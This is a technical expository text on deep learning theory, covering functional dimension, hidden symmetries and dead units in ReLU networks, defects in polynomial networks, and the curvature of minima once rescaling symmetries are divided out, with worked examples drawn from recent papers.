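In a network with a single hidden layer and no output ReLU, almost every weight setting reaches the bound. The 220-weight network reached it, with 220 − 20 = 200 independent ways to change its function. In networks with more layers, the number is below the bound in large regions of weight space.

The simplest cause is a dead unit, which stays off for every input even after small weight changes. A unit in the second hidden layer or later receives only zero or positive signals, so it is dead if its bias and all its incoming weights are negative. If the weights come from a distribution symmetric about zero, a unit with n inputs is dead in this way with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. By this count, a network with ten layers of ten units has about a 4% chance of containing a dead unit, and one with twenty layers of twenty has less than a 0.02% chance. The true chances are higher, because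 a unit is also dead if the earlier layers can never produce the combination of signals that would switch it on.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) uses "hidden symmetry" for any way to change the weights without changing the function, other than rescaling and reordering units. The paper describes three sources of hidden symmetry besides dead units.

Sometimes two connected units in neighbouring layers are never on for the same input. For example, in ReLU(ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) − 1), the outer unit is on only when x < −1, where the unit ReLU(x) is off. The weight between them, here −1, can therefore change slightly without changing the function, so the count of independent directions drops by one.

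A later ReLU can also erase detail that earlier layers created. In ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) − 3), the inner sum has a bend at x = 1, but it is still negative there, and the outer ReLU switches on only at x = 2. The network therefore computes ReLU(2x − 4). Moving the hidden bend a little only shifts the point where the outer ReLU switches on. Adjusting the outer bias has the same effect, so the bend's position adds no independent way to change the function.

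The same unit illustrates the remaining source: the signals that matter may not fill the space that contains them. Wherever the unit is on, the two signals it receives are x and x − 1, which lie on a line in the plane. Adding t to the weight on ReLU(x) and subtracting t from both the other weight and the bias therefore produces a total change of tx − t(x − 1) − t = 0, so the unit has three incoming parameters but only two that count.

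These cases occupy regions of positive volume, but in many architectures so do weights with no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues prove the second claim for every network in which no layer is narrower than the input. Earlier work had proved it for networks whose layers never get wider. Some networks that widen beyond the input size and later narrow below it fall outside both results.

### How often do random networks reach the maximum?

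Ruling out hidden symmetries directly is impractical, so Grigsby and colleagues estimated functional dimension instead in their 2023 experiments. The networks had one output and three to five hidden layers, and the input and every hidden layer had the same width of 5, 10 or 15. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 sets of weights from a standard ReLU initialization, with small random biases. They then computed the rank of the Jacobian on Gaussian inputs, using 100 times as many inputs as the maximum rank. The smallest network has a maximum rank of 80, so it needed about 8,000 inputs.

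The share of networks that reached the maximum was:

| Hidden layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The share falls steeply with depth and rises when the width and input dimension grow together. When only the hidden layers widened and the input dimension stayed at 5, the share fell slightly, so width alone does not explain the rise. Grigsby and colleagues tentatively suggest that, with more input dimensions, the surfaces where neighbouring units switch on or off are more likely to cross, so more pairs of units are on together for some input. They also suggest, again tentatively, that depth makes the activity of individual units more variable, which would produce more dead units and erase more detail.

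A sampled rank can be lower than the true number of independent directions but never higher, so each estimate is a lower bound, and an estimate that equals the maximum is exact. The percentages count only networks that reach the maximum. For the largest of these networks the maximum is 1,140, so a network with 1,139 independent directions counts as a failure. The low percentages for deep networks therefore don't mean that most of their parameters are redundant.

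In the shallower and wider networks, the estimated dimensions clustered at values spaced about one network width apart. The paper treats this spacing as unexplained, because a dead unit would normally lower the dimension by twice the width (its incoming and outgoing weights), and a pair of units that are never on together would lower it by one. But a dead unit in the last hidden layer of these networks has only one outgoing weight, so it lowers the maximum dimension by the width plus 1. Dead units in that layer may therefore account for some of the clusters.

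### Activation patterns determine the rank

In *Geometry-induced Implicit Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2024) explain where in weight space the batch functional dimension changes for networks with no ReLU on the output. An activation pattern lists which hidden units are on for each input in the dataset, and the possible patterns divide weight space into a finite number of regions. Their theorem is that the batch functional dimension is constant within each region, apart from a set of zero volume.

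Within each region the activation pattern is fixed, so each output score is a polynomial in the weights. The determinant argument for the 21-weight linear network therefore applies, and almost every point in the region has the highest rank that occurs in that region.

One of their examples is small enough to list completely. The network v ReLU(wx + b) + c has four parameters and one hidden unit, so its rank is at most 3. On the inputs 0, 1 and 2, it has six regions:

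| Inputs where the unit is on | Outputs at 0, 1 and 2 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | c, c, c | 1 |
| 0 | vb + c, c, c | 2 |
| 2 | c, c, v(2w + b) + c | 2 |
| 0 and 1 | vb + c, v(w + b) + c, c | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | c, v(w + b) + c, v(2w + b) + c | 3 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | Three points on a straight line | 2 |

Activating the unit on more inputs does not always raise the rank. When it is on for all three, the network is linear on the data, so only its slope and intercept can change.

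Within a region, the rank is also the dimension of the smooth surface on which the vector of outputs moves under small weight changes. The weights that leave all the outputs unchanged form another smooth surface, of dimension p minus the rank. Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, prove a similar result and describe the batch functional dimension as the local number of effective trainable parameters for the batch.

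If we allow any inputs instead of fixing one dataset, the largest rank depends only on which activation patterns the network can produce. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues call this maximum the computable full functional dimension. Their definition excludes inputs on the boundary between two patterns, so the value could be slightly lower than under the original definition, but random inputs are enough to find it. If one weight setting can produce every pattern that another can, the first has at least as large a dimension.

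### Why training might favour a lower rank

In the four-parameter example, the output at x = 1 always lies between the outputs at 0 and 2, so no weights can fit the labels 0, 1 and 0. The outputs with the smallest squared error are 0, ½, ½ and ½, ½, 0. For either one, the unit is on at only one end, and the rank is 2. The network can fit the labels 0, 0.2 and 1, and the weights that do so have rank 3.

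Bona-Pellissier and colleagues propose that something similar happens in large networks. The pieces with low rank tend to lie at the edge of the set of reachable outputs, and the reachable point closest to an unreachable target is on that edge. They call the resulting preference for low rank "geometry-induced implicit regularization". They illustrate the idea with a schematic but do not prove it for deep networks.

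They argue that the cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero, because a softmax cannot output a probability of exactly 1. This would keep the target out of reach even though large networks usually classify every training example correctly. They add that weights with exactly zero loss, if any exist, may lie where the training algorithm would not find them.

Their experiments use 6,000 training images of handwritten digits from MNIST and networks with three hidden layers of w units. At w = 30, the network has 25,720 parameters and 90 hidden units, so the maximum rank is 25,630. (The softmax shift would limit the rank of the output probabilities to 25,599, so the measured ranks presumably describe the scores before the softmax.)

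The rank on the training images fell steadily during 3,000 passes through the data. The rank on 20,000 test images also fell, but more slowly. On random Gaussian inputs, the rank started at the maximum and ended at 24,769, about 3% lower. The network already classified every training image correctly after 120 passes.

The gap between the number of parameters and the rank on real images widened as the networks grew. Networks with w = 12 or more fitted all the training labels, and the test error fell from 10.1% at w = 12 to 5.8% at w = 85. Up to w = 25, the training and test images gave nearly the same rank. Beyond that, the training rank fell below the test rank, and both grew increasingly slowly while the maximum rank kept rising almost in proportion to the number of parameters. On Gaussian inputs, the rank stayed at or near the maximum for almost every width.

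So a trained network can have nearly the largest possible functional dimension but a much smaller batch functional dimension on the images it was trained for. When the batch functional dimension is at its maximum, the outputs on that dataset determine the nearby weights up to rescaling, under mild conditions. The batch functional dimension usually reached its maximum on Gaussian inputs but did not reach it on digits.

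With ten scores each, 6,000 images allow a rank of up to 60,000, so too few examples cannot explain the lower rank at w = 30. Above about w = 65, though, the maximum exceeds 60,000, so the number of training images must limit the training rank.

### Noisy images and random labels

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues also trained the w = 30 network on images with added Gaussian noise. The network fitted the training labels at every noise level, but its test error rose as the noise increased. The rank on the training images also rose and came close to the maximum at the strongest noise. They attribute the higher rank to more complex inputs, which produce more varied activation patterns.

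Part of the rise probably occurs because noise makes blank border pixels vary. Each border pixel that is blank in every MNIST image removes 30 directions when w = 30. Noise restores these directions, even if the network has not learned a more complicated function.

Randomizing the labels avoids this problem because the images stay the same. The number of random labels ranged from 0 to 4,500 out of 6,000, and the networks still fitted them all. At w = 30, the test error rose from 8% to 73%, while the rank rose between 0 and 500 random labels and then stayed roughly level. The rank increased more clearly at w = 50 and w = 60, especially on the training images. This is the better evidence that rank follows the complexity of what the network has learned, although it comes from one dataset and one type of network.

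The numerical cutoff may also lower the measured rank. If training widens the range of singular values, some can fall below the cutoff even though no direction has become exactly flat.

### What it costs to compute

Backpropagation gives the Jacobian one row at a time. For the w = 30 network and its 6,000 training images, the matrix is 60,000 × 25,720, which is about 1.5 billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes in 64-bit precision. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues report that for large networks or datasets, finding the rank takes longer than building the matrix.

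Standard methods for computing the rank of J need a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of rows times the square of the number of columns, if there are more rows than columns. With a million parameters and a million rows, J would take up 8 terabytes and the calculation would need about 10¹⁸ operations. For a small batch, using JJᵀ takes less computation. This matrix, the batch's neural tangent kernel, has the same rank as J, and for 100 images with ten outputs it is 1,000 × 1,000, whatever the size of the network. Since the activation pattern almost always determines the rank, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues suggest looking for an algorithm that computes it from the pattern, without gradients.

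Finding the full functional dimension also requires enough inputs. Let q be the probability that a random input falls in the least likely activation region, and let n* be the smallest number of inputs that could reach the maximum rank if chosen perfectly. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues prove that if n is at least 2n*/q, then n random inputs miss the maximum rank with probability at most 4/(nq).

For a one-output network with functional dimension 80, n* is 80. If the rarest region has probability 1 in 1,000, then 160,000 random inputs miss the maximum at most 2.5% of the time. The 8,000 inputs in the 2023 experiments would give the same guarantee only if every region had a probability of at least 2%, which is unlikely in a network with many regions. Some of the 2023 estimates may therefore be too low, although the paper reports that its conclusions did not depend on the number of inputs.

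### What the count contributes to learning theory

Learning theory measures the complexity of a set of functions by how well they can fit arbitrary patterns. The pseudodimension is the largest number r such that, for some choice of r inputs and a threshold for each, the functions produce all 2ʳ combinations of outputs above and below the thresholds.

Suppose a network has one output, and its gradients with respect to the weights are linearly independent at r inputs, so the Jacobian for those inputs has rank r. Then for any choice of which outputs should rise and which should fall, some small weight change has that effect. If the thresholds are the current outputs, small weight changes can therefore produce all 2ʳ combinations of outputs above and below them. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use this argument to prove that functional dimension is a lower bound on a local version of the fat-shattering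 dimension, a related measure that requires the outputs to clear the thresholds by a margin.

Grigsby and Lindsey define the persistent pseudodimension, a local version of the pseudodimension. Its value at a given weight setting depends on how the network's outputs at nearby weights differ from its outputs at that setting. They prove that, for almost all weights in a ReLU network with one output, the persistent pseudodimension is at least the functional dimension. They also prove that it is at most the rank of the Jacobian when the Jacobian's entries are treated as polynomials in the weights instead of numbers.

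These two ranks differ for the toy model f(x) = θx + θ²x², whose derivative with respect to θ is x + 2θx². The model has one parameter, so its rank at any particular θ is 1. At x = 1 and x = 2, the derivatives are 1 + 2θ and 2 + 8θ. As polynomials in θ, neither is a constant multiple of the other, so the polynomial rank is at least 2.

The polynomials in a ReLU network are more restricted, because each term corresponds to a path through active units. For this reason, Grigsby and Lindsey conjecture that the persistent pseudodimension and the functional dimension are equal for almost all weights. The conjecture matters because a generalization guarantee needs an upper bound on complexity. A proof that functional dimension is a lower bound shows that a network is at least this flexible, but does not show how well it will do on new data.

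Covering numbers offer another way to use symmetries. A covering number is the number of functions needed so that every function the network can compute is within a distance ε of one of them. For p bounded parameters, its logarithm grows roughly like p log(1/ε). Rescaling lets us fix the size of each hidden unit's incoming weights, which reduces p by the number of hidden units. Reordering the units divides the covering number by up to M! for a layer of M units.

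These reductions are small in an ordinary network. For the w = 30 MNIST network at ε = 0.01, p log(1/ε) is about 118,000. Rescaling lowers this by about 414 and reordering by about 224, a total of roughly 0.5%. Any large reduction has to come from hidden symmetries or from considering only the weights that training finds.

The standard worst-case bound on the generalization gap (test error minus training error) is of order √(Lp/n) for L layers and n examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the w = 30 network trained on 6,000 images, this is about 4, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1. Replacing Lp with 24,769, the rank on Gaussian inputs after training, would still give about 2. A useful bound of this form would need a count well below 6,000, or a theorem that uses the lower rank on real data.

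In February 2024, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues wrote that a formal connection between their dimensions and the generalization gap was still missing. In December 2024, Grigsby and Lindsey supplied the link to a local complexity measure but left the generalization bounds to later work.

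## When does subtracting the known symmetries give the wrong dimension?

In deep ReLU networks, the functional dimension is often lower than the parameter count minus the number of rescalings, and it varies between regions of weight space. Polynomial networks, whose hidden units raise their input to a fixed power r instead of applying a ReLU, are easier to analyse because almost all weight settings have the same functional dimension. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) proposed this dimension as a precise measure of what such a network can express.

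Without biases, each output is a polynomial whose terms all have the same degree, r with one hidden layer and r² with two. A finite list of coefficients describes such a polynomial. For example, such a quadratic in three inputs has six coefficients, for x₁², x₂², x₃², x₁x₂, x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. The reachable functions therefore lie inside a space of known, finite dimension, which is possible only with polynomial activations. Given enough inputs, the dimension of the set of reachable functions equals the rank of the Jacobian at almost every weight setting.

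Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by cʳ leaves the function unchanged, so each hidden unit again has one rescaling direction. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (Finkel, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) uses **expected dimension** to mean the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, or the dimension of the surrounding space if that is smaller. The **defect** is the expected dimension minus the actual one.

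The defect can be zero even when the known symmetries explain few of the flat directions, because the expected dimension is capped at the dimension of the surrounding space. With squaring units, the 220-weight architecture has 165 flat directions, and rescaling explains only 20 of them. Subtracting those 20 from 220 leaves 200, but the surrounding space has only 55 dimensions, so the expected dimension is 55. The actual dimension is also 55, so the defect is zero.

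### A quadratic network with eight weights

The smallest interesting defect occurs in a squaring network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = v₁(w₁·x)² + v₂(w₂·x)²

It has eight weights and two rescalings, and the surrounding space has dimension 6, so the expected dimension is 6. To find the actual dimension, write the function as f(x) = xᵀSx, where

S = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂w₂ᵀ

S is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix, so it has six independent entries. It is also a sum of two rank-1 matrices, so its rank is at most 2 and its determinant is zero, which removes one dimension. Every symmetric matrix of rank at most 2 has this form, so the reachable functions have dimension 5 and the defect is 1.

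The Jacobian gives the same answer. At w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0, 1, 0) and v₁ = v₂ = 1, the function is f = x₁² + x₂². Small changes to w₁ add multiples of x₁², x₁x₂ and x₁x₃, and small changes to w₂ add multiples of x₁x₂, x₂² and x₂x₃. Changing v₁ or v₂ only adds multiples of x₁² or x₂². The term x₃² never appears, so the rank is 5.

The kernel therefore has three dimensions, one more than the rescalings provide. The term x₁x₂ shows where the extra one comes from, since a change to either unit can produce it and the two changes can cancel. When v₁ = v₂ = 1, the output is the squared length of the vector (w₁·x, w₂·x), and rotating this vector does not change its length. For general outgoing weights, the flat direction is

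δw₁ = −v₂w₂, δw₂ = v₁w₁

The changes in the two squared terms are then −2v₁v₂(w₁·x)(w₂·x) and +2v₁v₂(w₁·x)(w₂·x), which cancel for every input. If v₁ and v₂ have opposite signs, the weights move along a hyperbola instead of a circle. A network with m hidden units has one such rotation for each pair of units, or m(m − 1)/2 in total. A squaring network with ten inputs and five hidden units has 55 weights and an expected dimension of 50, but its actual dimension is 40.

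Adding a second output to the eight-weight network removes the rotation. The flat direction depends on the ratio v₁ : v₂, so two outputs with different ratios have different flat directions. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) uses the resulting 3-2-2 network as its running example. The network's dimension is 8, which equals its ten weights minus two rescalings, so there is no defect.

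Cubing instead of squaring also removes the rotation, because the two changes become multiples of (w₁·x)²(w₂·x) and (w₂·x)²(w₁·x), which don't cancel. Kileel and colleagues computed a dimension of 5 for the 3-2-1 network with r = 2 and 6 for every r from 3 to 6. Finkel and colleagues let the power vary continuously, using positive weights and nonnegative inputs. On six inputs, the Jacobian's columns for the hidden weights form a square matrix whose determinant is zero at r = 1 and r = 2 but at no other positive power. The dimension is therefore 6 at r = 2.01, although one of the six directions has so little effect that a numerical rank computation could easily give 5.

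### One hidden layer

For networks with one hidden layer and one output, a theorem that Alexander and Hirschowitz proved in 1995 settles the question. They studied sums of powers of linear functions, which are exactly what these networks compute. The defect is zero except in the squaring networks with at least two hidden units but fewer units than inputs, and in four other cases:

| Inputs | Power | Hidden units | Expected dimension | Actual dimension |
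|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 7 | 35 | 34 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 35 | 34 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 70 | 69 |

These are the exceptions that Massarenti and Mella (2025) list in *The Alexander-Hirschowitz Theorem for Neurovarieties*. (Kileel and colleagues print 15 instead of 14 in the last case.)

The fourth-power exceptions occur because some nonzero quadratic vanishes at all the weight vectors. With three inputs and five hidden units, for example, there are five weight vectors w₁, …, w₅. A quadratic q in three variables has six coefficients, so some nonzero q vanishes at all five vectors. Then q² and its first derivatives vanish there too.

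Some linear map from fourth-degree polynomials to numbers sends (w·x)⁴ to q(w)² for every w. This map sends the first-order effect of changing any weight to zero, because q² and its first derivatives are zero at all five weight vectors. All first-order changes therefore satisfy one linear equation, so the rank is at most 14. The same argument works for nine units with four inputs and 14 units with five inputs, because quadratics in four and five variables have 10 and 15 coefficients, one more than the number of units in each case.

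### Where deep networks lose dimensions

The expected dimension caps the count only by the size of the output space, but in a deep network an earlier layer can also limit the dimension. For example, a cubing network with two inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output has 14 weights. Subtracting one rescaling for each of the five hidden units leaves 9. The output is a ninth-degree polynomial in two variables, which has ten coefficients, so the cap doesn't apply and the expected dimension is 9.

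However, the second hidden layer receives only two signals, R and S, and each is a cubic in two variables with four coefficients. The output is c₁R³ + c₂S³, and we can absorb c₁ and c₂ into R and S. Eight numbers therefore determine the function, and the dimension can't exceed 8. Massarenti and Mella confirm by computing the Jacobian that it is exactly 8. (Their own figures are lower by one per output, because they ignore each output's overall scale.)

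The same reasoning explains a larger example of theirs, and the defect disappears when the first power rises from 3 to 4:

| Widths | Powers | Weights minus hidden units | Output coefficients | Coefficients entering the last hidden layer | Actual dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-3-2-1 | 3, 3 | 9 | 10 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 |
| 2-3-2-1 | 4, 3 | 9 | 13 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 9 |
| 4-16-10-1 | 3, 3 | 208 | 220 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 200 |

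Much larger defects are possible. Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, searched for the narrowest networks whose dimension equals that of the surrounding space. One is a squaring network with widths 2-3-4-4-10-17-11-12-4-2, whose surrounding space has dimension 514. Removing one unit from its first hidden layer lowers the dimension by 254, to 260, even though the number of remaining weights minus the number of rescalings is 549, which is still above 514.

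The dimension drops because only two units remain in the first hidden layer. The later layers compute two polynomials of degree 128 in two squared signals, with 129 coefficients each, or 258 in total. The first layer has four weights, but rescaling removes two of them. The dimension is therefore at most 258 + 2 = 260, which is the value Dao and Rodriguez computed. Kileel and colleagues show more generally that if a network is cut at any hidden layer, its dimension is at most the sum of the dimensions of the two parts minus the layer's width.

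### Conditions that rule out a defect

Usevich and colleagues reduce the deep problem to networks with one hidden layer. They split a deep network into overlapping blocks, each made up of one hidden layer and the layers on either side. In each block, they replace the number of inputs with the smallest width that the signal has passed through so far. If rescalings are the only flat directions of every block at typical weights, the same is true of the whole network.

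For a block with n inputs, m hidden units and k outputs, where n and m are at least 2, it is enough that

r ≥ (2m − min(k, m)) / (min(m, n) − 1)

If the layers never get wider and every layer has at least two units, the right-hand side is at most 2, so squaring is sufficient. With a single output, the last power has to be at least 3. For example, the eight-weight network narrows from three units to two to one, and squaring gives it a defect.

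Usevich and colleagues' general threshold applies when every layer before the output has a width of at least 2. The condition then holds if each layer's power is at least 2m − 1, where m is that layer's width, so a power of 19 is always enough for a network whose widest hidden layer has ten units. Finkel and colleagues' earlier bound required a power above 2,053, although they also proved that a power of at least 2 is enough when all layers have equal widths. Adding biases raises Usevich and colleagues' threshold to 2m + 1.

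Massarenti and Mella prove the 2m − 1 result differently, by finding the Jacobian's kernel explicitly and showing that it contains only rescalings. They also show that the required power must grow in proportion to the width. For example, a 2-10-2-1 network with a first power of 13 and a second power of 3 still has a defect, because two polynomials of degree 13 in two variables together have 28 coefficients and the expected dimension is 30. The block condition rules out a defect when the first power is 18 or more. Neither argument covers first powers from 14 to 17.

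Dao and Rodriguez note that nobody has systematically characterized the defective architectures. Coefficient counts at a narrow layer explain the deep examples above, but the fourth-power exceptions show that an architecture can be defective even when these counts don't predict it.

### Certifying the count with one rank computation

For a particular architecture, computing the Jacobian's rank at one weight setting can often show that subtracting the known symmetries gives the right dimension. The symmetry directions lie in the Jacobian's kernel at every setting, so the rank is at most p minus their number. If the kernel at one setting contains nothing else, the rank there equals this bound. By the determinant argument used for the 21-weight linear network, the rank then equals the bound at almost every other setting too, so the bound is the dimension of the reachable set.

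Graziani (2026) states this test in *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* for weights at which every matrix has full rank, no hidden unit is disconnected and no two units in a layer have proportional incoming weights. The cubing version of the 3-2-1 network passes at w₁ = (1, 1, 1), w₂ = (1, 2, 3) and v₁ = v₂ = 1. On Finkel and colleagues' six inputs, the 6 × 6 determinant is −17,496, so the rank is 6, which equals the eight weights minus the two rescalings.

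A low rank at one setting doesn't prove a defect, because that setting may be exceptional. Low ranks at several random settings are strong evidence, but a proof needs a separate upper bound, such as the determinant equation for symmetric matrices or a coefficient count at a narrow layer.

Rounding errors are also avoidable. Dao and Rodriguez use integer weights and keep only remainders after division by a prime. This can lower the rank but never raise it, so a rank found this way is a rigorous lower bound on the dimension. For example, the determinant −17,496 is zero modulo 3, because it is divisible by 3, but nonzero modulo 101.

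The certificate does not show that only one set of weights, up to rescaling and reordering, computes each function. Graziani studies a squaring network with four layers of two units, including the input and output, and the function with outputs (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². The identity

(x² + y²)² = (x² − y²)² + (2xy)²

lets the last layer build these outputs from different pairs of squares. If complex weights are allowed, there are exactly three inequivalent settings, two of them real. The Jacobian has full rank, 12 − 4 = 8, at all three. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such functions are exceptions and that, under the conditions of their block theorem, almost all weights are unique up to rescaling and reordering. Massarenti and Mella prove this for networks with at least two outputs when every power is at least 2m − 1.

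### What carries over to other activations

The determinant argument works for tanh, the error function and other analytic activations (those with convergent power series around every point). Like a polynomial, an analytic function that is not identically zero is nonzero almost everywhere. A tanh network has no rescalings, so finding rank p at one weight setting proves that almost all settings have rank p. However, the network's functions do not all lie in one finite-dimensional space, so no such space caps the dimension.

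For ReLU networks, the argument works only within a region of parameter space where the activation pattern on the chosen inputs stays the same. One rank computation can therefore certify the count for nearby parameter settings, but not for the whole architecture.

Usevich and colleagues suggest polynomial activations as a first step towards other functions, since polynomials can approximate most common activations on a bounded range. A close approximation to both the activation and its derivative preserves lower bounds on the rank, because sufficiently small changes to a matrix can't reduce its rank, but it may not preserve defects. In the eight-weight network, replacing z² with z² + εz³ breaks both the rotation and the rescalings, since the quadratic and cubic terms would need different compensating changes to the outgoing weights. The dimension rises from 5 to 8 for any nonzero ε. If ε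 is tiny, the three new directions barely affect the output on inputs of ordinary size, and the numerical rank would still be 5.

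## What does curvature mean once symmetries are divided out?

An old hypothesis holds that networks do better on new data when training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly in every direction, than at a sharp one. Testing it requires the sizes of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues, not just their number. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that symmetry makes those sizes arbitrary. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can change the curvature without changing the network's function, so every minimum with nonzero curvature has arbitrarily sharp equivalents.

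The model abx shows how. If the true slope is 1 and the inputs have mean square 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². At an exact fit, the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is a² + b². All the settings below compute the same function:

| Weights (a, b) | Nonzero eigenvalue | Highest loss within distance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.5 |
| (100, 0.01) | 10,000 | 50 |

Multiplying each weight by its own factor cᵢ divides the Hessian entry for weights i and j by cᵢcⱼ. This preserves the rank, so the zero eigenvalues stay zero while the others change.

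A measure that uses many eigenvalues instead of only the largest has the same problem. The 220-weight ReLU network has 200 nonzero eigenvalues at an exact fit with plenty of data. If we divide all its incoming weights by 1,000 and multiply its outgoing weights by 1,000, then by a theorem of Dinh and colleagues, at least 200 − 20 = 180 eigenvalues are at least a million times the original network's smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

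Measuring flatness by the volume of the surrounding low-loss region fails in the opposite way, because every minimum counts as equally flat. In the model abx, the weights with loss below ε lie between two hyperbolas. The area between them from a = 1 to a = A is 2√(2ε) ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

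The eigenvalue of 100 does affect training, because plain gradient descent is unstable near a minimum if its step size exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. The limit is 1 at (1, 1) and 0.02 at (10, 0.1). But the function is the same at both points, so we can't use this difference to judge how well it generalizes.

### Building the quotient

One remedy is to measure curvature in the quotient space, where each orbit is a single point. For the model abx, the orbit with slope s is the hyperbola ab = s, so s can serve as a coordinate on the quotient space as long as s isn't zero.

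A small weight change splits into a part along the orbit, in the direction (a, −b), and a part perpendicular to it. Only the perpendicular part changes the function to first order. The split depends on the choice of inner product, which assigns lengths and angles to small changes.

The ordinary inner product, with squared length da² + db², is unsuitable because rescaling doesn't preserve it. A step of 0.1 in b changes the slope by 0.1 at (1, 1) but by 1 at (10, 0.1). One that rescaling does preserve is

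da²/a² + db²/b²

This measures each change as a fraction of the weight. Rescaling multiplies a and da by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

With this inner product, the direction perpendicular to (a, −b) is (a, b), which raises both weights by the same percentage. The vector (a, b) has length √2, so a step of length 1 is (a, b)/√2. It changes the slope at the rate

b · a/√2 + a · b/√2 = √2 ab

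At an exact fit, the curvature is the square of this rate, 2(ab)². When the true slope is 1, the curvature is 2 everywhere on the orbit, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

The same steps work for larger networks. At a minimum of the loss, we take the ordinary Hessian H, keep only the directions across the orbit, and divide the second-order change in the loss by the squared length under the new inner product. This gives the quotient Hessian. If M is the matrix of the inner product, the eigenvalues of the quotient Hessian are the values h that solve Hv = hMv, excluding the zeros that belong to the orbit directions.

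In an attention head, invertible matrices replace the factor c. *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025) handles this with a matrix version of the same inner product. Where the small example divides da² by a², the matrix version multiplies by the inverse of GᵀG, where G is one of the two weight matrices whose product matters.

### What depends on the inner product

Requiring the symmetry to preserve the inner product doesn't determine which inner product to use, because rescaling also preserves b²da² + a²db², which da Silva and colleagues use as an alternative. With this inner product, the direction across the orbit is still (a, b), but its length is √2 |ab|, so the curvature at an exact fit is 2 whatever the slope.

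In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) choose a third inner product. They measure the size of a weight change by the root-mean-square change it causes in the outputs on the training data, which amounts to using the Gauss–Newton matrix as M.

These are the curvatures at exact fits to two different targets:

| Weights | Slope | Ordinary | da²/a² + db²/b² | b²da² + a²db² | Change in outputs |
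|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 1 | 100.01 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | 6 | 13 | 72 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 6) | 6 | 37 | 72 | 2 | 1 |

All three corrected curvatures are constant along each orbit. But under one inner product, the network with slope 6 is 36 times as sharp as the network with slope 1, while under the other two, both networks are equally sharp.

The 1s in the last column would appear for any model that fits its data exactly, with half the average squared error as the loss. At such a fit, the Hessian equals the averaged Gauss–Newton matrix, and measuring that matrix against itself makes every eigenvalue on the quotient equal to 1. The sum of the eigenvalues is then the rank, so Dong and Cheng's effective Hessian, applied to such a fit, counts effective parameters but can't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones.

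Dinh and colleagues also point out that a smooth change of coordinates can make a minimum sharper or flatter even without any symmetry. For example, if we describe a line by its slope s, the loss ½(s − 6)² has curvature 1 at its minimum, but the curvature becomes 36 if we describe the same line by ln s.

The rank and zero directions of the Hessian at a minimum don't depend on any of these choices. Changing the inner product multiplies the Hessian on both sides by an invertible matrix, which doesn't change the number of zero eigenvalues. Dividing out the orbits removes only the zeros that the symmetry forces, so the quotient Hessian has the same rank as the ordinary Hessian. An exact count of effective parameters is therefore the same either way.

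Counts that depend on the sizes of eigenvalues are less reliable. With an eigenvalue cutoff of 50, the model abx has one effective parameter at (a, b) = (10, 0.1) and none at (1, 1). Using the quotient Hessian makes the two settings agree, but the count still depends on the choice of inner product. Soft counts have the same problem.

Away from a minimum, even the sign of the curvature can depend on the inner product. At weights (1, 1) with a true slope of 6, the ordinary Hessian has curvature −3 across the orbit, while the quotient curvature is −8 with da²/a² + db²/b² and 2 with b²da² + a²db². These values differ because curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes along a straight path, and each inner product has its own straight paths. Dong and Cheng therefore warn that restricting the ordinary Hessian to directions across the orbit is not enough in general. The correction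 it needs is proportional to the gradient, so it vanishes at a minimum. The Gauss–Newton matrix contains only first derivatives and needs no correction, which is another reason to prefer it for counting in a network that hasn't finished training.

### What a remaining zero means

Dong and Cheng call flatness along an orbit "false flatness" and flatness that remains on the quotient "intrinsic flatness." They prove that if the quotient Hessian at a minimum has only positive eigenvalues, all equally good weights nearby lie on the same orbit. If a zero eigenvalue remains, the minimum has a degeneracy that the removed symmetry does not explain, and the zero alone is not enough to identify the cause.

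Sometimes the cause is a lack of data. In the 220-weight ReLU network, dividing out the rescalings still leaves the 150 zeros that come from having only 50 examples. Dong and Cheng's inner product can't be used with so few examples, because it assigns length zero to every change that doesn't affect the network's outputs on them. This network needs at least 200 examples for the inner product to work, and a large network with more parameters than data will usually have too few.

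A zero can also remain because the list of symmetries was incomplete. In the eight-weight squaring network, dividing out only the rescalings leaves one zero, which comes from the rotation that mixes the two hidden units.

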